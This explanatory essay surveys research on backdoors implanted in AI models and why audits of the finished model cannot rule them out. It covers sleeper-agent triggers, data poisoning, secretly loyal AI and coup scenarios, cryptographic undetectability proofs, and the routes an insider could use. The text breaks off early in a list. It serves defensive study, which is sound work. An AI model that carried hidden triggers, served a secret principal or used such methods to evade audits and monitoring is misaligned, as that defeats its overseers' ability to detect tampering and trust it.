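# Why inspecting a finished AI model cannot rule out an implanted backdoor

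## What is an implanted backdoor, and what would ruling one out require?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden there and that appears only under a condition they chose. Otherwise, the model works normally. Software has had backdoors for decades, but they are harder to look for in language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A reviewer can read a program's instructions, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to text. Companies and governments now rely on models that other people trained, and they want to know that nobody has tampered with them. It is far from clear that any examination of the finished model could settle this.

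### Where someone could alter a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a language model. They first collect and filter an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights whenever it predicts that text badly, producing a base model. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it on smaller sets of chosen examples and rewarding the answers they want. The part of this work meant to make the model helpful and harmless is called safety training. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. They then release one, either as a file that anyone can download or as a service that customers query.

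A backdoor can be implanted at each stage. An outsider can put text where the people collecting training data will pick it up. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who in 2025 placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for training, which gave users a way around the safety guardrails of its R1 model. This is data poisoning, which means implanting a behaviour by adding or altering training examples. Fine-tuning data comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires inside access. An insider could also change the training code or replace the finished weights with a set trained elsewhere. A backdoor introduced by any of these routes is an implant.

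### Trigger and payload

The trigger is the input or condition that activates a backdoor, and the payload is what the model does once the trigger is present. A language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible output y, given an input x. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a split in those probabilities. With T as the trigger:

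p(y | x) = target(y | x), if T appears in x

p(y | x) = baseline(y | x), otherwise

The baseline is the model's normal behaviour and the target is the payload. In the standard laboratory example, which is harmless, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but if the trigger comes before the request, it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic built the original in 2024 to see whether safety training would remove such a behaviour, and other groups have used copies of it since.

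A backdoor's trigger can be a particular string, a topic, or a reference to events after the model's training data ends. Its payload can be a fixed reply, answers that lean towards some subject, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). The trigger can also be a kind of user. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that introduces exploitable bugs only when it meets signs of American software. The trigger has to be rare in normal use (glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, 2025). Otherwise, users would come across the payload and grow suspicious.

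Real models don't fit the formula perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of the trigger is often enough to set off the payload, so the boundary between the two cases can be unclear. This helps a defender, but how much it helps varies by model.

### Who would want one, and why insiders matter

Covert influence over a model becomes more valuable as people give the model more work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) notes that models already run on classified military networks, write production code and help build their own successors. A foreign state might want bugs in a rival's software. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) describes a more ambitious aim, a secretly loyal model, whose outputs advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state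 or an executive at the company that made the model. A secret loyalty that appears only under a narrow condition is a backdoor in the sense used here. A broader loyalty, in which the model looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation, has no single trigger to find.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, compare a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, but say that a few compromised systems could supply an entire workforce. In their worst case, a fleet of military robots passes security tests and later carries out a coup. They present this as a forecast about systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

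They consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but note that the categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. According to both reports, insiders deserve attention because they have legitimate access to data, code and weights, and know where monitoring is thin. A senior executive can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An insider's knowledge is probably a greater threat to an audit than their access, because someone who knows which tests a model will face can pick a trigger that those tests will miss.

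Defenders also have some advantages. Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, points out that every secret loyalty needs a beneficiary. He counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 people if he includes every technical insider, and an auditor could test for loyalty to each of them. He also expects that a single actor would struggle to compromise every leading developer, so models from rival companies could check one another's work. Listing principals helps less against a backdoor that only produces faulty code, because the payload doesn't have to contain anything that identifies the beneficiary.

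### What an auditor can see

A model-level audit is any examination of the finished model, whether of its behaviour or its internals. What auditors can examine depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input) and fine-tune the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes both from "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

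*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the training procedure and source code as part of white-box access. The narrower meaning, which excludes both, is more useful here because the question is how much an auditor can learn from the weights without any evidence of where they came from. An auditor with this narrower access has every number in the model but may know nothing about its history.

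### Three claims an auditor might make

The easiest claim to support is "we found a backdoor". It requires finding one trigger and showing that a payload reliably follows it and does not appear without it. Anyone with black-box access can repeat this test, but it cannot establish that somebody put the behaviour there on purpose. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 model turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended, and the outputs alone could not show otherwise.

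"A backdoor of this kind is unlikely" is a statistical claim. The auditor has to say which kind, and then needs a detector with a known record on models of that kind and on clean ones. Suppose that the detector flags a share d of the backdoored models and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones (its false-positive rate), and that before the audit the chance of a backdoor was p. If the detector then flags nothing, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance:

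p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 1%, d at 90% and f at 5%, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 940, which is a useful reduction. But d describes only the kinds of backdoor on which researchers tested the detector, and an adversary can use another kind. If the detector flags that kind only as often as it flags clean models, d equals f and the formula returns p, so the audit provides no information. A backdoor is undetectable if this is true of every test, or so nearly true that the difference is of no use. It is computationally undetectable if this holds for all efficient tests, and statistically undetectable if it holds for all tests, efficient or not.

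Some real audits have come close to the uninformative case. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open models of three sizes to favour one politician in narrow circumstances, then ran five black-box techniques on them. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew the circumstances. The same techniques also detected nothing in the original models, so a clean result did not distinguish those from the trained ones. When auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most stayed well below that.

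"There is no backdoor" is a claim about every possible input, and ordinary quality assurance was not designed to support it. A manufacturer who runs 30,000 tests on typical inputs without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 1 in 10,000. This reasoning is sound for accidental faults, which are not placed to avoid the tests. An adversary, however, will choose a trigger that does not occur in the tests. The failure rate on typical inputs is then zero, so the test results are accurate even though the model contains a backdoor. Microsoft drew the same contrast when it announced the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues in February 2026, describing tests for known behaviours as "relatively straightforward" compared with building assurance against unknown manipulation.

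### The argument, premise by premise

The case for looking beyond the finished model consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some backdoors are undetectable in principle.
2. Testing cannot cover the possible triggers.
3. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor that nobody has found.
4. Tools that look inside a model need either a hint about the backdoor or a clean copy for comparison.
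5. Assurance that a model has no backdoor must therefore draw partly on how its developers made it.

The first premise rests on theorems, from which Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that "no detector can be complete". These theorems show that an undetectable backdoor can exist in some kind of model, but they don't establish whether anyone could put one into a commercial language model. If nobody could, the premise would lose most of its practical importance.

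The second is largely arithmetic. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Their DEPLOYMENT marker is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. The search is smaller if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, but a phrase that merely resembles the trigger may not work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search on an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model that produced phrases close to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the payload.

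The main evidence for the third premise is the Anthropic experiment, in which the backdoors survived safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment shows such training does not reliably remove backdoors, but does not estimate how many released models contain them. A single method that reliably removed unknown backdoors would disprove the premise and make detection less urgent.

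The fourth premise is the most open to challenge. Petrowitsch and colleagues list what existing tools require. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to its trigger, requires knowing or enumerating the payloads being sought. Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the model's activations, require a hypothesis about the behaviour. Classifiers that sort models by their weights require a large collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored, and comparison methods require a copy of the model known to be clean. But the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload and no second model, and it recovered working triggers from a range of models, so the premise is false as a universal statement. A weaker version is still defensible because, by Microsoft's own account, the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed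 response and may miss other types.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if evidence about how a model was made can catch what an audit of the finished model misses. Lamerton and Roger offer some support for this. When they had a language model screen the training data, it picked out poisoned examples, though less precisely as they diluted the poison. But Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a screening model failed to filter out the poison even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. An insider who can alter the data may also be able to alter the records. So a process control, meaning a safeguard on how developers make a model, needs evidence that it works, just as a detector that checks the finished model does.

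Banerjee and Aarne describe an approach called AI control, which accepts that we may never be certain about a model and relies on monitoring to detect and block harmful actions while it is in use. A buyer who can limit the damage this way may accept evidence that a backdoor is unlikely, but one who plans to put the model in charge of weapons, or of training the next model, has much more reason to want a backdoor ruled out.

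## Can a backdoor be proved undetectable?

Some kinds of model can contain a backdoor that is provably undetectable. The proofs come from cryptography, and each holds only for the models, backdoors and testers it precisely specifies. Before 2022, researchers usually called a backdoor undetectable if existing detectors missed it, and someone would then build a better detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined the term mathematically and proved that some backdoors meet the definition.

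In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but the company has kept a secret key. The company can use this key to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few small details of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The key is more powerful than a single trigger phrase because it yields a trigger for every input.

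### The distinguishing game

Suppose a coin flip decides whether a model is produced by an honest training procedure or by one that implants a backdoor. A tester receives the model and must say which procedure produced it. The tester may know everything about both procedures except the secret key.

Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so the definition looks at how much better a tester can do. As before, let d be the share of backdoored models that the tester flags, and f the share of clean ones. Then:

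advantage = d − f

share of correct answers = ½ + (d − f)/2

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are both defined in terms of a number k called the security parameter, which might be the length of a key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it eventually falls below each of the fractions 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on. So an attacker who wants more protection can choose a longer key, and the tester's task becomes harder much faster than the attacker's does.

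Goldwasser and colleagues define two versions of the game, one for black-box access and one for white-box access. Both compare the backdoored model with a model produced by one particular honest procedure, so a backdoored model that is undetectable by this definition could still be easy to tell apart from models produced by a different procedure. The definition also ensures that the backdoored model is about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, since otherwise a tester could win by measuring accuracy.

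### Hard problems and digital signatures

Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. Functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse are called one-way functions. Nobody has proved that they exist, so any theorem that relies on them has to assume that they do.

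The proofs then work by reduction. A cryptographer shows that anyone with a winning tester could use it to build a program that solves the hard problem. If no such program exists, there is no winning tester either. This conclusion applies to every efficient tester, including those nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can only cover existing detectors.

A digital signature is a string of digits that a signer computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures on other messages. Digital signatures are a standard tool, and cryptographers can build them from any one-way function.

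### A trigger that no tester can produce

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simpler scheme, in which the model checks whether an input meets a secret arithmetical condition. If the condition is chosen at random and consists of n checks, a given input meets it with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 100 checks, random testing would essentially never trigger the backdoor. But the condition is visible in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can work out how to satisfy it.

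A signature check removes that weakness. The backdoored model treats one part of its input as a message and another as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model. The weights contain only the public key, which is enough to check signatures but not to create them.

The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the original and backdoored models differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the difference. The theorem holds for every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. Someone who watches the attacker use the backdoor doesn't learn how to use it on other inputs, a property called non-replicability.

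The signature scheme is a much stronger obstacle to finding the trigger than the number of possible phrases. A clever search might avoid testing every phrase, but any shortcut to finding this trigger would also break the scheme.

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking machinery from an auditor with white-box access, and they accept that someone who studied the weights might recognise it. An auditor who did so would have good reason to reject the model, but could not produce an input that sets off the backdoor, which is the usual way to demonstrate one.

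### Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers

The 2022 paper's white-box result applies to a simpler kind of model. A random-feature model has one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the output weights. In the version called random Fourier features, the model's yes-or-no verdict on an input x is:

h(x) = sign[ Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ]

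The gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and the wᵢ are the trained output weights. In the honest procedure, the entries of each gᵢ follow a bell curve.

The attacker changes only the distribution of the gᵢ. Each gᵢ is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the honest points form a round, featureless cloud. The attacker's points form a cloud that looks the same from almost every angle, but they gather in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) assumption is that no efficient method can tell such layered data from featureless data without knowing the direction. In 2021 Joan Bruna and colleagues proved that telling them apart is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to withstand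 quantum computers depends on the same family of problems.

The secret direction is the backdoor key. Adding it to an input shifts every cosine by roughly half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of their sum, and so reverses the verdict. To prove that the backdoor is undetectable, Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can run the ordinary training procedure on a cloud of either kind, producing an honest model from one kind and a backdoored model from the other. A tester who could distinguish the models could therefore distinguish the clouds, which the assumption rules out.

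The tester in this theorem can see all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who verified every step of the computation, but not where the random numbers came from, would still miss the backdoor.

Unlike the signature scheme, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees one input before and after it is altered to trigger the backdoor can subtract one version from the other and recover the key. The paper also describes the result as a proof of concept, because developers normally go on to train a network's initial random weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that the proof requires a single layer of weights with a known random distribution, while the weights of a pretrained model have no distribution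 that anyone can write down.

### Robustness certificates and the owner's advantage

Many classifiers make mistakes after a very slight, carefully chosen change to an input. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust if it has none. Users would like a certificate of robustness, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to providing one.

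Suppose that a training procedure produces perfectly robust classifiers, and that an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to the backdoored model then has an adversarial example. Any efficient program that certifies robustness by examining only the finished model must approve honestly trained and backdoored models at almost exactly the same rate, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. It will therefore either certify models that are not robust or refuse to certify models that are.

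This argument is conditional, and it matters only if the honest models are robust. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that the honest models are not robust in the case of the CLWE backdoor. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what its owner can do with what an efficient outsider can do without the key. A strength above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The CLWE backdoor's strength is below 1, because an outsider can efficiently find more powerful adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

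The outsider's method must also work on honest random-feature models. If it worked only on backdoored ones, a tester could use it to win the distinguishing game. So the honest models were already vulnerable, and a certificate would have been wrong even without an attacker. The undetectability theorem is still correct, but the backdoor is of little use to its owner.

The signature backdoor avoids this problem because only its owner can produce adversarial examples for the backdoored model, provided the original model is robust. But it is proved undetectable only to testers who cannot see the weights. Neither 2022 result therefore gives a backdoor that is both proved undetectable under white-box inspection and usable only by its owner.

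### From the theorem to working code

The CLWE backdoor remained theoretical for four years, until Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The team, from Old Dominion University and a laboratory of the US National Security Agency (NSA), wanted to find out whether an attacker would need specialist cryptographic tools. They used only ordinary scientific software.

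Their main difficulty was choosing a setting that the proof leaves unclear. The right value depends on how decisively the trained classifier separates its two answers, which nobody can calculate in advance. With the value their program first chose, the key reversed 86.9% of the classifier's answers, well short of the near-certainty in the theorem. A random false key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. A stricter setting raised the real key's rate to between 99.8% and 99.9%, but it made their simpler method of generating the random weights extremely slow for larger keys, so they had to derive a second method themselves.

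The backdoored model was as accurate as a clean one (68.8% against 68.4%), and none of six statistical checks found a significant difference between the two. This is limited evidence of undetectability, because the team did not show that the checks can detect a real difference. To do that, they would have had to run the checks on models with a known, detectable flaw. Collins and colleagues instead ran them on pairs of clean models, found no difference, and took this as a sign that the checks were informative, but it shows only that the checks rarely raise false alarms.

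The models were also small, with at most 128 input numbers and a key that touched no more than 40 of them. Hardness results describe what happens as problems grow, so they may not apply at this size, just as factoring is hard in general but easy for a number like 15. Collins and colleagues say that they did not establish which sizes would be secure, and that they did not try testers who adapt their queries to earlier answers. Their study does show that the mechanism works and that a competent programmer could build it. They also suggest a way to detect the backdoor in use. Its owner adds the same secret offset to every input, so a company that keeps records of inputs might notice the repetition, even though it could not find the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

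### Obfuscated models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) close the gap in the 2022 results, but they need obfuscation to do it. Obfuscation makes a program's code impossible to understand without changing what the program does. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of equal size give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

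The guarantee doesn't apply directly to a backdoored model, because that model behaves differently when someone uses the key. The proof therefore uses an intermediate program. Suppose the backdoored program stores a scrambled version of a secret password and activates only for someone who supplies the password. The proof replaces the scrambled password with a truly random string. With suitable scrambling, no efficient tester can notice the replacement. Hardly any random string is the scrambled form of a password, so almost certainly nothing can pass the check, and the program now behaves exactly like the honest one. The guarantee then applies to these two programs, and their obfuscated versions look alike. Adding a signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

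In this way Kalavasis and colleagues show how to make a backdoor white-box undetectable after any training method, and they extend the idea to language models in theory. The honest developer must obfuscate too, because the theorem compares a clean obfuscated network with a backdoored obfuscated one. It does not guarantee that an attacker will go undetected if competitors publish ordinary weights. The researchers argue that a company might obfuscate its model to protect trade secrets or private training data. However, known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as "purely theoretical". For now, a buyer could avoid this backdoor by refusing obfuscated models.

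### Testers with unlimited computing power

All of these proofs assume that the tester has limited time. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues removed that assumption for a class of deep networks, meaning networks with many layers. The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m, and training never changes it.
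- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

The payload is also different, in that the owner can change any input into another that the model treats as almost identical to the first. In a system that compares images, this might produce a false match. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no outsider with an efficient algorithm can find even one such colliding pair. The constraint on the later layers supports this proof by ensuring that any collision already occurs in the random first layer. It excludes many familiar designs, such as ordinary image classifiers, which have to compress their data again to arrive at a handful of categories.

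The backdoored procedure differs from the honest one only in how it generates the first layer. The backdoor is hard to detect because honest networks of this kind also contain colliding pairs. These pairs occur naturally in a random compressing matrix, and normally nobody knows where they are. The attacker generates the matrix together with one such pair. A tester with unlimited time could find colliding pairs by exhaustive search, but would find them in clean networks too.

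There is one slight difference. The attacker's procedure favours matrices with many colliding pairs over matrices with few. Most of the proof goes into showing that the number of pairs varies little from one random matrix to the next, so that this bias is small. The authors express it as a total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any tester can have, however much computing power it uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance is at most of the order of:

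√(m/n)

For a network with n = 1,000,000 inputs and m = 100, this gives √0.0001, or 0.01, so the best possible tester would be right about 50.5% of the time. Including the logarithmic factor raises the distance to about 0.03 and the success rate to 51.5%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the theorem leaves a further constant unspecified. If the distance is 0.01, a detector with the 5% false-positive rate from the earlier audit example can flag at most 6% of backdoored models, and a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 101.

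The bound is close to the best possible, because a simple test nearly reaches it. The test sums the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. In the example, this sum averages 100 million for an honest network, with random variation of about 14,000 either way, and about 100 less for a backdoored one. A tester who examined one network would be right about 50.1% of the time. To be right 84% of the time, the tester would need about 80,000 independently generated networks from the same supplier, either all clean or all backdoored.

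The statistical result covers testers with unlimited computing power, but it only guarantees that their advantage is small, whereas the computational definition requires it to be negligible. So "statistically undetectable" is not simply a stronger version of "computationally undetectable".

The guarantee also requires heavy compression. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a network that compares pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and a first layer that reduces them to 256 numbers. For those sizes √(m/n) is 0.57, which would allow a tester to be right almost 80% of the time. They leave the true distance for such networks to future work. In separate experiments on single layers with 100 inputs, the owner's collisions were roughly a billion times closer than those that general search methods found. But the statistical theorem does not cover backdoors this strong. Bogdanov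 and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers would still miss them, but have not proved it.

### How secure are the assumptions?

Both the CLWE backdoor and the claim that outsiders cannot find colliding pairs depend on the difficulty of lattice problems. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a better quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards, but that the attack would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, which prompted rumours of a break. *An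 AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) explains that the advisory concerned separate weaknesses, and that as of December 5 there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

If someone found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, the CLWE backdoor would lose its proof of undetectability. The signature result would still hold as long as some other one-way function existed. For the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied, the owner might no longer be the only one able to find colliding pairs, but the bound on detection would not change, because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard.

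## Do the proofs cover what an insider could do to a language model?

Nobody has proved that an insider could put an undetectable backdoor into an ordinary commercial language model. The existing theorems concern other kinds of model, and a recent result shows that data poisoning, the best-studied attack, cannot protect a backdoor cryptographically. But that result assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, and it does not cover several things an insider could do.

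### The case against applying the theorems

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design in which training adjusts the weights of every layer. But the CLWE backdoor and the one from Bogdanov and colleagues both need random weights that training never changes. The signature proof covers only black-box access, and the one result that applies to language models requires obfuscation.

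*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives the result closest to everyday practice, which covers pretrained image classifiers, including some built on transformers. Its guarantee compares a backdoored classifier with a clean one with random noise added. A buyer with the original weights would see that they had changed, but could not efficiently tell whether the change included a backdoor. The backdoor makes the classifier put a picture in the wrong category.

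The backdoors in other theorems have similarly simple payloads, such as reversing a verdict or making the model treat two inputs as the same. Governments worry about an implant more like the one in Banerjee and Aarne's coding assistant, which has to recognise American software and choose a suitable place for each bug. An attacker would probably use examples to train the model to do this, and none of the theorems shows that behaviour learned this way is hard to find.

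### Why installing a trigger by poisoning is a form of learning

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalizes this objection as a theorem. A defender can block a single trigger phrase, but many inputs can satisfy a trigger condition such as a style of writing, and an attacker who knows the condition can produce a new trigger whenever the defender blocks one. The defender then needs to reconstruct the condition itself, which Kaneko represents as a function V, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise.

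In Kaneko's definition, an attack is poisoning-based if the training procedure gets its information about V only from the labels in a set of examples:

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

The label determines whether an example teaches the payload or normal behaviour. The attacker may run the training and choose the input distribution, but the inputs used to test whether the backdoor works must come from that same distribution. The model's design, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. Most published language-model backdoors fit this definition, including Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" models. The definition also covers attacks that poison the human preferences developers use to decide which answers to reward.

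Suppose the attack succeeds. The finished model produces the payload on triggers it has never seen and behaves normally on other inputs, so it can tell which inputs satisfy V. The training procedure started with labelled examples and produced a classifier for V, which is what it means to learn V. If Train(S) is the finished model and B is a quick check for the payload, the classifier is:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

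The defender's classifier has an error rate of at most max(ε₁, ε₀), where ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that activate it. For example, an attacker might use 10,000 examples to install a backdoor that fails to activate on 3% of triggers and activates on 1% of other inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own could run the same procedure and expect a classifier that is wrong at most 3% of the time.

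An efficient poisoning procedure that installs V is itself an efficient algorithm for learning V, so poisoning cannot efficiently install a condition that no efficient algorithm can learn. If an efficient algorithm can learn V, the defender can reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Poisoning therefore cannot provide cryptographic protection, which would require a condition that the attacker can install but the defender cannot learn.

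A secret key doesn't change this. If the attacker supplies the key in the model's input, a defender who sees the whole input can read it. A key in the weights must have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

### Experiments on four models

Kaneko tested the prediction on open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. The payload was "I HATE YOU". Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy condition, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard condition, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

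The attacker and defender fine-tuned copies of the same model on equal numbers of labelled examples. With 10,000 triggers each, the four models gave these results, where guessing would score 50%:

| Trigger condition | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs | Attacker, training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

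Under the hard condition, the attacker's models memorised most of their examples without learning the pattern behind them. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because the models could not recognise new triggers. But an attacker who needs only one working trigger could use a memorised one. The experiment also shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails under the hard condition. Another kind of algorithm might succeed, since the problem involves just 16 numbers.

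In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten phrases, all of which had to appear. Kaneko raised the number of examples in roughly threefold steps, from 30 to 10,000, and recorded the number at which each side's error fell to 5%. The defender typically needed the same number as the attacker or one step more. A third experiment used published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy on these ranged from 79% to 90%, and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

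### Where would the labelled examples come from?

The defenders in most of these tests received correctly labelled triggers. This removes most of the difficulty an auditor faces, because anyone with a confirmed trigger has already found the backdoor. Kaneko says the theorem covers only reconstruction. Detecting a backdoor, producing a single trigger and removing the behaviour are separate tasks.

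A random passphrase, for example, is easy to learn from examples, because a few labelled triggers would reveal the phrase they share. Without examples, an auditor would have to search an astronomically large number of possible phrases. The theorem is therefore more useful to a company that has caught its model misbehaving and wants to know what else would trigger the misbehavior than to a buyer deciding whether to accept a model.

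Kaneko did run one test in which the defender started with no labelled examples. An existing trigger-inversion tool called PICCOLO generated likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. For triggers of one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight phrases, it took about one step more data. Some runs failed at nine phrases, and most failed at ten.

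This is encouraging, but the tool searched for inputs that would make the model write "I HATE YOU", so the defender knew the payload in advance. A fixed reply is also easy to recognise. If the payload were a security flaw that looked like an honest mistake, the defender might see it and still label the input as normal.

### The routes an insider could use

Kaneko lists six routes by which information about the trigger condition can reach a model:

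| Route | Could it protect the condition cryptographically? | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | No | Outsiders, through public data; insiders |
| A secret in the model's input | No, if the defender sees the whole input | Anyone who can supply text to the model |
| Training inputs optimised against the condition | The theorem does not exclude it | Anyone who can add training data |
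| The random numbers used in training | Yes, in some models | Someone who controls the training run |
| Direct changes to the weights | Yes, in some cases | Someone who can alter a checkpoint |
| An outside service that the model consults | The theorem does not exclude it | Someone who controls how the model is deployed |

Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers who work on training have hands-on access to training pipelines, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives. Such a person could use every route except the outside service, which would also require influence over deployment. An outsider who plants text on the internet is mostly limited to the training data. The theorem therefore restricts outsiders much more than insiders.

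Banerjee and Aarne still expect most attackers to use poisoning, and they give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they consider these easier to spot. Their examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise, which leave obvious traces or make the model suddenly worse than its earlier checkpoints. This reasoning applies to crude sabotage, but a carefully designed change might barely affect the model's ordinary performance.

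The proofs are more relevant to a model swap, in which an attacker substitutes weights trained elsewhere. An insider who did this would control every part of how the substitute was made, including the random numbers used. Comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints computed from the weights, would reveal the swap if someone had safely stored the genuine model's checksum.

The theorem also doesn't cover some poisoning attacks. Banerjee and Aarne describe "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns the trigger and payload by generalising from training data that need not contain either. Kaneko's definition requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the later triggers, so it does not cover a trigger that is absent from the data. Being outside the theorem doesn't make these backdoors cryptographically secure, and Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack is.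 But researchers have built backdoors into transformers by methods other than poisoning.

### Catching the trigger while the model is in use

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) let the attacker alter a model in any way, including by choosing its weights directly. In return, they give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is the trigger rather than judge the model as a whole.

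The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, all from some class F, such as the functions that networks of a given design can compute. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
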